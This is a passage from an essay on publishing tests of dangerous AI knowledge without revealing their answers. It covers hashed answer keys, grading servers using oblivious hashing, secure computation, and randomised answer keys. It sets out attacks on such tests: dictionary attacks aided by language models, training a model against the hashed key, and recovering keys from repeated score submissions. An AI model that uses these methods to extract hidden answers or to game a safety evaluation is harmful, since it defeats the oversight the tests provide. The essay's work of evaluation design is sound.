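Ben, who is American, first writes "Aluminum, 660.3 °C". Following the rule, he changes the spelling, removes the comma and the unit, and rounds the number, so his code is also 7c1e. Carla finds 933 kelvin in a table and subtracts 273 to get 660, so her code is 7c1e as well. The evaluator sees three identical codes and keeps the item, without having learned from the experts which metal they named. It publishes the question, the rule and the code.

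A developer then asks its model the question, and the model replies, "The metal is aluminum, and it melts at about 660 °C." The developer's software extracts the name and the number, normalises them to "aluminium 660" and hashes the result with the question as the salt. The code is 7c1e, so the model gets one point.

Another model replies, "Aluminum, which melts at 1221 °F." This is also correct, since the melting point of 1220.6 °F rounds to 1221. But 1221 °F converts to 660.6 °C, which the software rounds to 661. The texts "aluminium 660" and "aluminium 661" differ by one character but have completely different codes, so the model gets no points, just as if it had named the wrong metal.

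The evaluator could prevent this failure by rounding to the nearest ten degrees, but some answers would still fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and an attacker would have fewer temperatures to try.

Using the question as the salt creates a similar risk. If the evaluator corrects a typing error in the question after the experts have hashed their answers, correct answers to it will no longer match the hash. The same happens if a developer's software replaces a straight apostrophe in the question with a curly one. The evaluator should settle the wording before the experts hash their answers, and publish the program that does the normalising and hashing so that nobody has to write their own.

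Bricman recommends questions with narrow, well-defined answers, such as a chemical's standard name or its representation in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure in a line of text. One molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so everybody would have to use the same software to choose among them. Questions whose answers need a sentence of explanation are unsuitable.

### When right answers fail to match

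Requiring identical codes can remove many good items from a test. Suppose three experts know the answers to 1,000 sound items, but each independently writes an answer in the standard form only 80% of the time. All three will do so on 0.8³, or about 51%, of the items, so the evaluator would discard about 488 of them because of differences in spelling, rounding and punctuation.

Better formatting would preserve considerably more items. If each expert writes the standard form 95% of the time, the evaluator keeps 86% of the items, and keeping 90% would require a rate of about 96.5%. The evaluator could also accept an item when any two of the three codes match, which would keep about 90% of the sound items even at the original 80% rate (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Bricman asks for consensus without saying how many experts have to agree. A two-thirds majority is probably better for a small panel, but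 it would also keep some items on which the third expert has a real objection.

The evaluator sees only two copies of 7c1e and one different code. It can't read the answers, as it would in an ordinary test, to find out whether the third expert wrote "aluminum 660" or "tin 232". It can ask all three experts to check their formatting and hash again. If the codes still differ, the experts would have to compare their answers, and more people may learn a dangerous fact.

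The filter also cannot catch mistakes that the experts share. If they all learned the same wrong figure from the same textbook, their codes will agree, and a model that gives the right figure will fail. If every expert is American, they may all forget the British spelling rule and agree on "aluminum 660", which no developer who follows the rule can match. Developers would see only that their models kept failing the item.

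Requiring several experts to know each answer also limits the test to answers that are fairly well known within the field. If only one of the experts knows an answer, the others will leave it blank and the question won't pass the filter. Bricman wants answers to be "obscure, yet unambiguous" because obscure ones are harder to guess, but this requirement tends to remove them. An evaluator could recruit more experts with the same narrow speciality, but for some dangerous subjects there may be very few.

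Models also lose points for formatting. If a model can answer 70% of the questions correctly and its developer gets 80% of those answers into the standard form, the score is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A hashmark therefore tends to understate a model's knowledge, since right answers often fail to produce a matching hash and wrong answers almost never produce one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, understating is worse than overstating because it makes the model look safer than it is.

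The evaluator can measure this error by adding harmless practice items with readable answers. If the developer's software rejects 20% of the practice answers that a person would judge correct, the developer can fix the software or divide the main score by 0.8 to roughly estimate the share of questions the model answered correctly. This estimate assumes that the dangerous answers are no harder to format than the harmless ones, which may well be false if the dangerous answers involve unusual names or units.

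### What guessing costs

An attacker can download a hashmark and run a dictionary attack on it, as a thief would on stolen passwords. In some ways the hashmark is the easier target. People can choose a password that nobody would guess and change it after a theft, but an expert can't choose or change the answer to a factual question. A website can also lock an account after several failed attempts, but nobody can limit guesses against a file on the attacker's own computer.

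Without a salt, an attacker could hash a list of ten thousand chemical names once and compare the results with every hashed answer in the test. Because each item's question is its salt, the attacker has to hash the list again for each item. But the questions are public, so the salt doesn't slow down an attack on a single item.

The remaining option is slow hashing. Bricman suggests argon2id, a hash function that OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, recommends for storing passwords. He would make it much slower than a website could tolerate, since developers and experts can wait longer than somebody logging in. He reports that with 128 rehashings and 100 MiB of memory, one fully occupied core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. The large memory requirement is meant to hinder attackers with graphics processors or custom chips, which can do many small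 computations at once but may not have 100 MiB for each.

The reported rate is doubtful. The copy of the paper that Bricman posted on a forum gives the same memory and rate but 32 rehashings instead of 128, which should take about a quarter of the time. Bricman revised the paper on 25 December 2023, so one of the numbers may be a correction. The rate also seems too slow for either setting. Making 128 passes over 100 MiB in a minute means processing about 213 MiB a second. Current processors can usually read and write memory many times faster than that, so an efficient program would probably need well under a minute. An evaluator should time the setting on current hardware and then assume that an attacker's computer is faster.

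The table shows how long one core takes to try a whole list, at the reported rate and at a rate six times faster. An attacker who tries the candidates in random order finds the answer, on average, halfway through.

| What the attacker has to try | Candidates | At one hash a minute | At one hash every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Four multiple-choice options | 4 | 4 minutes | 40 seconds |
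| Every metal, with its melting point | about 90 | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| A model's best guesses | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 minutes |
| A list of common chemicals | 10,000 | 167 hours | 28 hours |
| Every string of eight lower-case letters | 209 billion | 397,000 years | 66,000 years |

An answer of eight random letters cannot be guessed at either rate, but real answers are rarely random. Hashing gives almost no protection to yes/no questions or to multiple-choice questions, the format that WMDP uses.

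A longer answer is not always harder to guess. The drink-can question asks for a metal and a temperature, but the temperature follows from the metal. An attacker with a table of melting points has to try only about ninety candidates, one per metal, instead of all 270,000 combinations of ninety metals and three thousand possible temperatures.

The attacker can also split the work across cores. At the slower rate, a hundred cores would test 10,000 candidates in 100 minutes. If a rented core costs five cents an hour, the search costs about $8.

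The evaluator could make the hash even slower, but this also slows honest grading. A developer needs one hash per item and an attacker needs one per guess, so an attack that takes 100 guesses takes 100 times as much computation as grading the item, however slow the hash is. If each hash took ten minutes on one core, a developer would need 167 core-hours to grade one run of a 1,000-item test. An attacker would still recover any answer that was among their first 100 guesses within 17 core-hours.

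Language models make short lists of guesses much easier to produce. In what Bricman calls likelihood prioritisation, the attacker uses a model to rank the candidate answers and tries the most likely ones first. Even a model that does badly on the test can be useful for this, because its pass@100 (the share of questions it gets right at least once in 100 attempts) can be far higher than its pass@1 (the share it gets right in one attempt). A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly per attempt would usually fail that question in a test, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, it is 63%.

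At one hash a minute, trying 100 guesses for each of 1,000 items would take 1,667 core-hours, or about $83 at five cents per core-hour. The attacker wouldn't recover every answer, and those left hidden would probably be on the topics where the model is weakest, which may make them the most valuable. But the attack would still cost far less than hiring the experts.

This calculation applies to the evaluator too. It receives the codes before anyone else, can consult people who know the subject, and has plenty of time. The protocol stops an honest evaluator from coming across the answers by accident, and it stops a thief who copies the evaluator's files from getting a readable key. It doesn't stop an evaluator, or a single employee, who is willing to spend a few hours guessing. The key is therefore only as secure from the evaluator as the answers are hard to guess. If a question has a hundred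 plausible answers, the evaluator could find the right one if it tried.

### Is a guessable key acceptable?

Bricman admits that slow hashing and salting are the only features of the protocol that hinder a model-assisted attack, and he has two replies.

The first is that a hashmark only has to be expensive and unattractive enough to break that an attacker would sooner look for the knowledge elsewhere. This is the right standard, and most security works this way. A hashmark meets it when the answer is one of billions of possible strings. It may also meet it when the answer is in a library, since an attacker could look there instead. But the items that most need protection have answers that are hard to find by other means, and for those, spending a few dollars on computing to break the hash could easily be the cheapest route.

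The standard also becomes harder to meet over time. Bricman recommends higher settings as computing power gets cheaper. A website can raise them by hashing each password again when the user next logs in, but an evaluator can't rehash copies of a hashmark that people have already downloaded. Better models will also need fewer guesses to find the right answer. An evaluator that publishes a hashmark should therefore consider whether the answers would survive an attack using models released several years later, at least if the answers will still be dangerous by then.

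His second reply is that a good guesser already knows something. If a model gets the right answer within a hundred attempts, it arguably had limited knowledge of the answer already, and the attacker has taken less from the hashmark than it seems. Bricman acknowledges that a program that tries every sequence of characters will also find the answer eventually, and nobody would say that it knows any chemistry. So he suggests treating knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by how efficiently somebody narrows down the candidates. A brute-force attacker is extremely inefficient, somebody with a dictionary is better, somebody with a dictionary and a model is better still, and an expert needs only one or two attempts.

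This idea is sensible, and it can also be used to measure how much the attacker gains. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible answers, all equally likely at first. Picking the right one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits of information. A model that cuts the list to 100 has supplied half of that, about 6.6 bits. The hashmark supplies the other half by showing which of the hundred is right, so the attacker learns as much from the test as they knew beforehand.

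The second half may be much more useful in practice. A baker who knows that one of a hundred croissant recipes works might have to bake a hundred batches to find it. With a hashmark, the baker could find it in under two hours without baking anything. Bricman concedes that this kind of confirmation could be valuable to bad actors. It could be the most useful thing an attacker gets when testing a candidate physically is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

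His replies justify publishing hashed answers that are very hard to guess or only mildly harmful if recovered, but not a dangerous answer with a few hundred plausible alternatives. Before publishing an item, an evaluator could ask several strong models and an expert who has not seen the answer to list their best hundred guesses, then have the item's author check whether the answer is among them. The evaluator should use models it can run itself, so that no developer sees the question.

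### Training a model against the test

Somebody could also use a hashmark to train a model, rewarding it whenever a code matches. Bricman considers this a potentially greater risk than the loss of some answers, because the resulting model might also be able to answer questions outside the test. He gives two reasons why such training would be difficult.

Grading with a hashmark is all or nothing. A trainer who could see the key might give a model partial credit for "aluminium 650" and so lead it gradually towards the right number. With a hashmark, "aluminium 650" and "gold 1064" both score zero, so the trainer can't reward the better answer.

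This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since had a lot of success training models on mathematics and programming with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. The method requires the model to get the right answer at least occasionally, so that training can reinforce it. Bricman's argument therefore still applies to questions that a model never gets right, because every reward is then zero. But hashing gives little protection to a question that the model answers correctly one time in fifty.

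His other reason is the computing time that hashing requires. With 1,000 items and 16 attempts at each, one round of training would take 16,000 hashes, or 267 core-hours at the reported rate. That is inconvenient, but the trainer doesn't have to repeat all of it in every round. Once one attempt at an item matches, the trainer has the answer in readable form and can check later attempts by comparing text, which takes almost no computation. The small size of most tests is probably a greater obstacle, because a few hundred short answers don't teach much of a subject and a model might simply memorise them.

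Hashing the answers prevents accidental contamination by keeping them out of the text that developers collect from the web, but a developer could still spoil the test by deliberately recovering the answers and training on them. According to *CapBencher*, a 2026 proposal for publishing benchmarks without fully disclosing their answers, participants can fit their models to a test even when its organisers keep it private and return only scores, because each score helps them adjust the next submission. A hashmark gives them more help, since they can check every item separately on their own.

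### Unlocking questions in stages

Bricman suggests hiding some of the questions by splitting the test into stages. The evaluator would encrypt the second batch, and readers would need correct answers from the first to work out the decryption key. The key could be a hash of the correct answer to one of the first questions. Because everyone can see the published hash of that answer, the evaluator would make the key by hashing the same answer with a different salt, such as the word "stage2", and keep the result secret. In the drink-can example, anyone who knows "aluminium 660" can compute the second hash and open the next batch, but someone who has only the published hash, 7c1e, can't. The evaluator could also make the key from all the correct answers in the first batch joined together. In the most extreme version, each stage is a single question, and a reader has to answer every question so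 far to see the next.

This is a problem in a protocol where the evaluator doesn't know the answers, because somebody has to encrypt the second batch, and making the key requires an answer from the first. An expert who knows that answer could compute the key and either give it to the evaluator or encrypt the batch themselves. The other experts also need to read the later questions to check them, so the stages hide those questions from the public but not from the people who build the test.

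When the key is made by joining ten answers together, an attacker can still recover the answers one at a time, because the evaluator has also published a separate hash for each. Nobody could grade the first batch without those hashes. If each question has 100 plausible answers, the attacker needs at most 1,000 guesses, or about 17 core-hours at the reported rate. Without the separate hashes, the attacker would face 100¹⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try, but a developer could learn only whether its model got all ten right.

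Stages also distort the score. A model that answers each question correctly and in the right format 90% of the time will get a whole batch of ten right, and so unlock the next batch, only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With one question per stage, it would answer nine questions on average before its first mistake. On a chain of 100 questions it would score about 9%, although it can answer 90% of them correctly. A developer could get past the mistakes by guessing answers, but using the test would then require a dictionary attack on it.

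The protection lasts only until somebody opens a stage and posts the questions. Bricman notes that stages would make the protocol more complicated and would partly work against the use of decoys. Staging might be worthwhile for a few very sensitive questions at the end of a test. For most tests, it would lose too much information about the model for the little secrecy it adds.

### Straumli and the missing hashmarks

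When Bricman posted the paper on the forum, he said Straumli might circulate a couple of trial hashmarks in the following weeks and asked readers to look for weaknesses before then. The company later announced a talk about five ideas to help developers, evaluators and regulators cooperate. One would let AI companies learn whether a competitor was ahead of them by more than a certain margin, such as 10%, without revealing their own progress. Another was a system of tamper-evident certificates for test results. Straumli said hashmarking was the only one of the five it was already using, and invited safety-conscious organisations to get in touch if such tools could help them.

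Straumli seems to have offered help with building and running tests of dangerous knowledge in which the developer, the evaluator and the experts would not have to share the answers. There is no public record of its customers, if it had any. Neither a hashmark nor a named model's score on one seems to have been published. Straumli's three public code repositories hold a programming tool, the company's web page and some infrastructure code. The company may have used hashmarks privately, but its own statement is the only evidence for this.

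The company did receive money for another test. Open Philanthropy's undated grant notice, *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, describes a recommended grant of $400,000 for a project led by Bricman to measure how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. The notice doesn't mention hashing. Tests of this kind often ask an agent to break into a practice computer and find a random string hidden there. Such a string would be ideal for a hashmark, because it has exactly one spelling and nobody could guess it. But knowing it doesn't help anyone attack a real computer, so the only reason to hide it is to prevent cheating.

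No hashmark has been published, so the most important practical numbers are unknown outside the company. One is the share of sound items that would be lost because real experts format their answers differently. The other is how many hashed answers an attacker with a good language model would recover. An evaluator could measure both safely with a few hundred questions on harmless subjects such as cookery or metals. It would ask specialists to follow the protocol, publish the result and offer a prize to whoever recovered the most answers.

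## Grading when a hashed answer can be guessed

Slow hashing does little to protect an answer with only a hundred plausible alternatives, because attackers can check their guesses on their own computers. The evaluator can protect it better by keeping one input to the hash secret, so that nobody can check a guess without querying a server.

### A secret key on a grading server

A keyed hash mixes a secret number, k, into the text before hashing it. This number is also called a key, but here it will be the hash key, to distinguish it from the answer key. In the notation used for hashmarks, the code for item i becomes

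hᵢ = H(N(aᵢ), qᵢ, k).

Someone who has the question and the code but not k can't test even one guess. The developer can't be given k, because it could then run a dictionary attack. It sends its model's answer, "aluminium 660", to a grading server, which computes the keyed hash, compares it with the stored code and replies yes or no. The hash can be fast, so grading takes almost no computation.

The server can also limit attempts. If each developer may submit three answers per item, an attacker with a list of 100 equally likely candidates has a 3% chance of finding the right one. But an attacker with 34 accounts could try the whole list, so the evaluator has to tie accounts to real organisations and watch for groups that work together.

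Whoever runs the server can read every answer that developers submit. If the experts use the same server to compute their codes, the operator can read the answer key too. So a keyed hash protects the answers from outsiders but not from the operator. Stolen codes are useless without k, which the operator can store in a separate tamper-resistant device. But a thief who gets both the codes and k can guess answers offline as before, and faster, because the hash is no longer slow.

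The server also has to keep running. If the evaluator runs out of money and switches it off, nobody can grade a model on this kind of test, whereas a hashmark downloaded years ago still works.

### Hashing an answer the server cannot read

An oblivious pseudorandom function computes a keyed hash without showing the text to whoever holds the key. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) using Prime-Order Groups* (Sullivan and Wood, 2021), a draft technical specification, defines it as an exchange between a client and a server. The client gets the hash but learns nothing about the key, and the server's operator learns neither the text nor the hash.

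Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a version that uses powers. Applied to a test, it has four steps:

1. The developer's software converts the question and the model's answer into a number, M. It picks a random secret number β, computes X = M^β and sends X to the server.
2. The server raises X to the power k and sends back X^k.
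3. The developer's software removes β by raising the reply to the power β⁻¹, the number that undoes β. This leaves M^k, the keyed hash of the answer.
4. The developer compares M^k with the code that the expert obtained for the correct answer in the same way.

This example of the exchange uses very small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Suppose "aluminium 660" converts to M = 3, the developer picks β = 4 and the hash key is k = 7. The developer computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12. The server computes 12⁷, which leaves 16, and returns 16. The powers of 3 repeat after eleven steps, so only the remainder after dividing an exponent by 11 matters. Raising to the power 3 therefore undoes raising to the power 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves 1. The developer computes 16³, which leaves 2. This matches 3⁷, the keyed hash, which the developer has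 obtained without receiving k or sending M.

The operator can't work back from 12 to the answer, because every possible answer has some β that would produce 12. The developer could find k in this example by trying all the possibilities, but real systems use numbers so large that finding k is infeasible with known methods on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could find it, which matters if an answer will still be dangerous in thirty years. *A Maliciously-Secure Post-Quantum OPRF from Crypto Dark Matter* (Aranha, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version designed to resist both quantum computers and participants who cheat.

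The hash key is still a single secret that someone could steal, so Baum and colleagues split it among several servers using Shamir secret sharing. In the small example, the evaluator could hide k = 7 in the line f(x) = 7 + x and give three servers the points f(1) = 8, f(2) = 9 and f(3) = 10. One point gives no information about k = f(0), but any two points determine it. The first two give k = 2 × 8 − 9 = 7.

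The servers can use their shares without putting k back together. The first server raises the developer's 12 to the power 2 × 8, an exponent that wraps round to 5, and returns 18. The second raises 12 to the power −9, an exponent that wraps round to 2, and returns 6. The developer multiplies the replies to get 18 × 6 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16, the same value a single server would have returned. If one server is offline, another can take its place.

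Key servers also stop an evaluator from guessing the experts' answers in private, as it could with a hashmark. If the experts obtain their codes from the servers, the evaluator has to send a request to test each guess, and the number of requests is limited. The answers are safe unless enough of the servers' operators conspire. An evaluator could choose operators that are unlikely to do so, such as a university, a government institute and a nonprofit in three different countries.

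Hiding the answers from the servers makes it harder to limit attempts. A server that receives only the number 12 can't distinguish a developer answering a hundred questions once each from a developer answering one question a hundred times. Sullivan and Wood describe a partly oblivious version, in which the client and server add public text to the secret text. If the public text is the item's number, the servers can count attempts at each item without seeing the answers.

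The evaluator also has to decide whether to publish the codes or keep them in a grading database. If it publishes them, developers can compare answers themselves without anyone else learning which were right. But anyone who later steals the hash key can test guesses against every copy of the list. If the codes are in a database, the evaluator can change the hash key after a theft, and the database can return a total instead of a result for each item. The database's operator would still see which items a model got right, but not what it answered.

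### A working precedent in DNA screening

SecureDNA uses this kind of exchange every day to check whether orders placed with makers of synthetic DNA include part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences could help someone evade the check or draw attention to new threats. The SecureDNA Foundation launched the system in late 2022, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025).

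The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, obtains a keyed hash of each one from the key servers and sends the hashes to a database. The database holds the keyed hashes of hazardous pieces and returns a decision on the order. Each participant has a counterpart in a test:

| In SecureDNA | In a test | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Developer | The orders, or the model's answers, in readable form |
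| Scientist who adds a hazard | Expert | The hazardous sequence, or the correct answer |
| Each key server | Each key server | One share of the hash key |
| Database | Grading database | The keyed hashes |

In principle, nobody needs to have the whole list in readable form. Baum and colleagues say that scientists could add new threats without revealing them to the server operators or even to one another. They also describe how the servers can create the hash key together, so that it never exists on any one machine, and regularly replace their shares of it. To steal the key, a thief then has to break into enough servers between two replacements.

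Baum and colleagues used a prototype of the system to screen more than 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. Its key servers had modest four-core processors and handled about 4,400 base pairs per second. The whole prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. Nearly every base pair begins at least one new piece to hash, so the servers could hash the answers to a 1,000-item test in about a quarter of a second. At the rate Bricman reports for slow hashing, the same answers would take 17 hours on one core.

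A hash matches only an exact copy, but SecureDNA also has to recognise sequences that differ slightly from those on its list. It therefore predicts harmful variants and adds their hashes to the database. Experts could do the same for variations in spelling and rounding. If Anna submits codes for "aluminium 660", "aluminum 660" and "aluminium 661", a model that converts 1221 °F to 661 °C will still get its point.

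Even without learning anything, a dishonest or faulty key server could spoil the results by returning wrong numbers. Correct answers would then fail to match, and a dangerous model would look safe. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, describe a check that SecureDNA now uses. The client adds one request to each batch, chosen so that the product of all the requests, before blinding, is a number whose correct keyed result the client already knows. It then multiplies the unblinded replies together and checks that the product matches that result. The check added less than 5% to the computation in every setting the researchers tested.

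The comparison with a test is less reassuring about guessing. Sherman and colleagues explain that SecureDNA's servers count how many sequences each customer has submitted in the past 24 hours and compare the count with a limit. They found that an earlier version weakened these limits because it did not reliably identify who was asking. Version 1.1.0 corrected this. The SecureDNA team told them that the system's main defence is monitoring for unusual behaviour.

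A large DNA company may need hundreds of millions of hashes a day, so SecureDNA's request limits have to be generous. These limits still work because there are far too many possible DNA sequences for an attacker to try them all. If a test question has a hundred plausible answers, an attacker can find the right one in at most a hundred requests, so a test would need a limit of a few attempts per item.

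The consequences of a leak may also differ. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy an important goal, noting that a much simpler design would suffice without it. The most sensitive test answers resemble the newly discovered hazards, so an evaluator should expect more determined attackers than SecureDNA's team does.

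The technique is also used outside biology. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes a similar exchange, in which a user's device blinds a query to check whether an item is on a list that Google has hashed with a private key. Nobody seems to have published an AI model test that uses the technique.

### Running the whole test on hidden data

Oblivious hashing hides the answers, but the developer still has to read the questions. Secure multi-party computation can hide the questions as well. It lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another.

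Addition is the simplest case. Suppose the developer has the number 5, the evaluator has 8, and sums wrap around at 100, so that 105 becomes 5. The developer splits 5 into 91 and 14, keeps the 91 and sends the 14. The evaluator splits 8 into 60 and 48, keeps the 60 and sends the 48. The developer then adds 91 and 48 to get 39, and the evaluator adds 60 and 14 to get 74. Together these make 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct sum. Each party has seen only one random-looking piece of the other's number. Multiplication takes more messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

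*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for testing models on private benchmarks. One of its options applies the method using EzPC, a system for secure computation. The developer supplies the model's weights, the evaluator supplies the questions and answers, and their computers exchange scrambled numbers until they have the score. Neither side can read the other's data, and nobody has to read the model's outputs, so no file of dangerous text exists at the end.

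That is more protection than any form of hashing gives, and it was very expensive. Rajore and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on Lambada, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage:

| | Ordinary run by a trusted third party | Secure computation with EzPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 0.053 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Time for 5,153 questions | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
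| Data sent | 25.5 GB | 198,997 GB |

The secure version took about 230 times as long and sent almost 39 GB for each question. The network was probably the bottleneck, because even at the computers' connection speed of 24 gigabits per second, sending 39 GB in one direction would take about 13 seconds. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each question would take at least five minutes and the full test more than two weeks.

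A dangerous-capability evaluation would be much more demanding. Current frontier models are far larger, and they may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, whereas Lambada requires only one word. EzPC also assumes that all participants know the model's architecture, which leading developers usually keep secret, and that they follow the protocol honestly. Other systems do not assume honesty. The grading has to be a fixed calculation, such as an exact match, because no person can look at the outputs.

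Rajore and colleagues expected the overhead to keep falling and said that these systems were sending less data every year. Comparable measurements on a recent frontier model are hard to find, so it isn't clear how far this has gone. Adoption does seem limited. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptography, trusted hardware and blockchains, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI and these technologies are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. For large models, an enclave is the more practical way to hide both the questions and the weights. It added only about 1% to the running time in the Lambada trial, but its users have to trust the hardware.

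### Publishing an answer that is deliberately random

In the *CapBencher* method, the evaluator changes each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes the question and just one of those answers in readable form. This needs no server or secret computation. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) presented an early version under the name PhishBencher.

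In one example, the question is "What is 3 times 6?", and the answer is 18. The evaluator adds an instruction to randomly add or subtract 1, so both 17 and 19 are correct. The evaluator then picks one of them at random, say 19, and publishes it as the answer. A model that knows the product is 18 has an even chance of matching the published answer. This is true even if the model always adds 1, because the evaluator chose at random.

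A model that can answer every original question will therefore score about 50% on the new version. A model trained on the published key may memorise the 19 and score higher. Since a model could also beat 50% by luck, Ishida and colleagues use a binomial test, which gives the probability of a score at least that high by chance. On 100 questions, a model that can answer every original question without access to the key has a less than 0.2% chance of scoring 65 or more, so a model with such a score has almost certainly used the key.

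A model that scores below 50% may still have memorised published answers. A model that had memorised 40 of the 100 published answers but learned nothing about the subject would score 40%, the same as a model that had memorised none of them but learned 80% of the material.

Ishida and colleagues report that the changed benchmarks rank models almost exactly as the originals do, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. They also found that the alarm worked on models they had trained on translations of the test, especially translations into similar languages. If wrong answers rarely match by accident, the evaluator can estimate a model's score on the original questions by doubling its new score, but this also doubles the random error. For a model that knows 80% of the subject, the standard error on 100 questions rises from 4 percentage points to almost 10. Ishida and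 colleagues call the loss of precision slight, which is fair for a benchmark with thousands of questions but not for a small one.

The evaluator can lower the maximum expected score further by having the model add 1, 5, 10 or 15, chosen at random, to its answer. A model that has not trained on the key can score at most 25% on average. Contamination then tends to show after less training on the key, but it becomes harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

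All this helps against contamination but hardly hides a hazardous answer. Someone who reads the question and the published 19 knows that the true answer is 18 or 20. If there were 10,000 plausible answers, the key has supplied more than 12 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the right one. Common sense is often enough to choose between the remaining two, and here the answer must be 18 because 20 isn't a multiple of 3. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. If the croissant question had a published answer of 31 minutes, the difference between 30 and 32 minutes wouldn't matter to a baker.

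Questions without numerical answers are even harder to handle. For those, Ishida and colleagues suggest asking the model to add a random word, "apple" or "orange", after its answer. They recommend this only if the evaluator doesn't mind disclosing the true answer, which the added word doesn't hide.

An evaluator could still use the idea in a hashed test by having the experts randomise their answers before obtaining keyed hashes of them. A score well above 50% would then suggest that someone had extracted the key and trained on it. The evaluator would have to double the scores, though, or a dangerous model would look only half as capable as it is.

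### What repeated totals reveal

An attacker who changes one answer and resubmits can learn from the total score alone whether the new answer is right, as the Canberra and Sydney example showed. Bricman considered cryptographic accumulators, which condense a set of answers into a single code, but found that an attacker could still test one answer at a time.

An attacker can quickly recover a whole key from total scores. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The attacker first answers A to everything, then changes the first answer to B. If the total falls, A was right, and if it rises, B was right. If it stays the same, one more attempt decides between C and D. This takes an average of one and a half submissions per question, so the attacker has the complete key after about 150.

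Developers can exploit the same leak without trying to read the key. Ishida and colleagues simulated this with evolutionary model merging, in which a program combines existing models and keeps the combinations that score best. The program received scores from a private test with a 50% ceiling but never had access to the answers. Some merged models still scored above the ceiling.

Limiting submissions is the most direct defence. The total score on a 100-item test can take 101 values, so each submission reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The key to 100 questions with four options each contains 200 bits, so an attacker needs at least 31 submissions to be sure of recovering all of it by any method. But an attacker who cares about only one item can test a guess with two submissions, so a strict evaluator would allow only one per developer.

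This makes the test less useful to honest developers, who want to test several versions of a model and repeat runs to see how much the score varies. A formatting mistake in the only submission would also ruin the result, so developers need harmless practice items. Since every new model is a good reason to submit again, the limit will loosen over the years unless the evaluator replaces the questions.

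Rounding the total makes the effect of changing one answer harder to see. If the server rounds to the nearest 5, totals from 68 to 72 all appear as 70, and those from 73 to 77 as 75. But an attacker whose score appears as 75 can replace answers with nonsense, one at a time, until it drops to 70. The true total is then 72, and any change that gains a point will bring back the 75. So the attacker needs only a handful of extra submissions to get around the rounding. Meanwhile, honest users can't distinguish a model that scored 73 from one that scored 77, and two models that scored 72 and 73 appear to be five points apart.

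Adding random noise to the total works better because there is no boundary to find. Bricman mentions differential privacy, which uses noise to protect individual entries in a dataset while keeping the overall result informative. In its basic form, the evaluator chooses a number ε and adds enough noise that changing any one answer in the key alters the probability of each published score by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so an attacker who thought "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally likely to be right could become at most 62% sure of either from one noisy score.

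The standard way to do this for a total has a typical error of about 2.8 points. On a 100-item test, it raises the standard error from about 5 percentage points to 5.7, a small loss of precision for a single published score.

The protection weakens with every submission, because the attacker can average the noise away. Ten submissions raise the factor to e⁵, or about 148, which guarantees very little. If the attacker submits each of two versions 64 times, the average totals will show a one-point difference fairly reliably. The server could return the same noisy score whenever it receives the same answers, but the attacker could get fresh noise by replacing one nonsense answer with another. The server therefore has to limit submissions as well as add noise. Noise also makes the score harder to trust, since a dishonest evaluator could shift the result by a few points and blame chance.

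Noise is hardest to tolerate when the evaluator wants a separate score for a few high-stakes items hidden among decoys. An error of 2.8 points is minor in a total out of 100, but on ten items it could turn a score of 3 into 6. The evaluator would have to publish such a score without noise, share it with very few people, or grade each model on those items only once.

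## Grading written answers against a secret rubric

Hashing and secure computation only work for answers that a computer can check by a fixed rule. More realistic tests require explanations, plans and troubleshooting advice, which somebody has to read and judge. For example, OpenAI's system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (the testing report published with the model) lists a test of whether the model can find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. Grading such answers requires a rubric, and a good rubric can be more dangerous than a list of short answers.

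### Why exact matching fails

UK AISI relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. It explains in *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* that open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and that a model can't answer them by ruling out wrong options. In *Long-Form Tasks*, which UK AISI published in December 2024, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a harder kind of test. It asks for step-by-step instructions that would take an expert several hours to write. A good answer is expected to exceed 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words.

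Experts can often reach the same goal by several published methods, so no normalisation rule will turn two good plans into the same text. Looser comparisons, such as counting shared words, often miss differences in meaning, as Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

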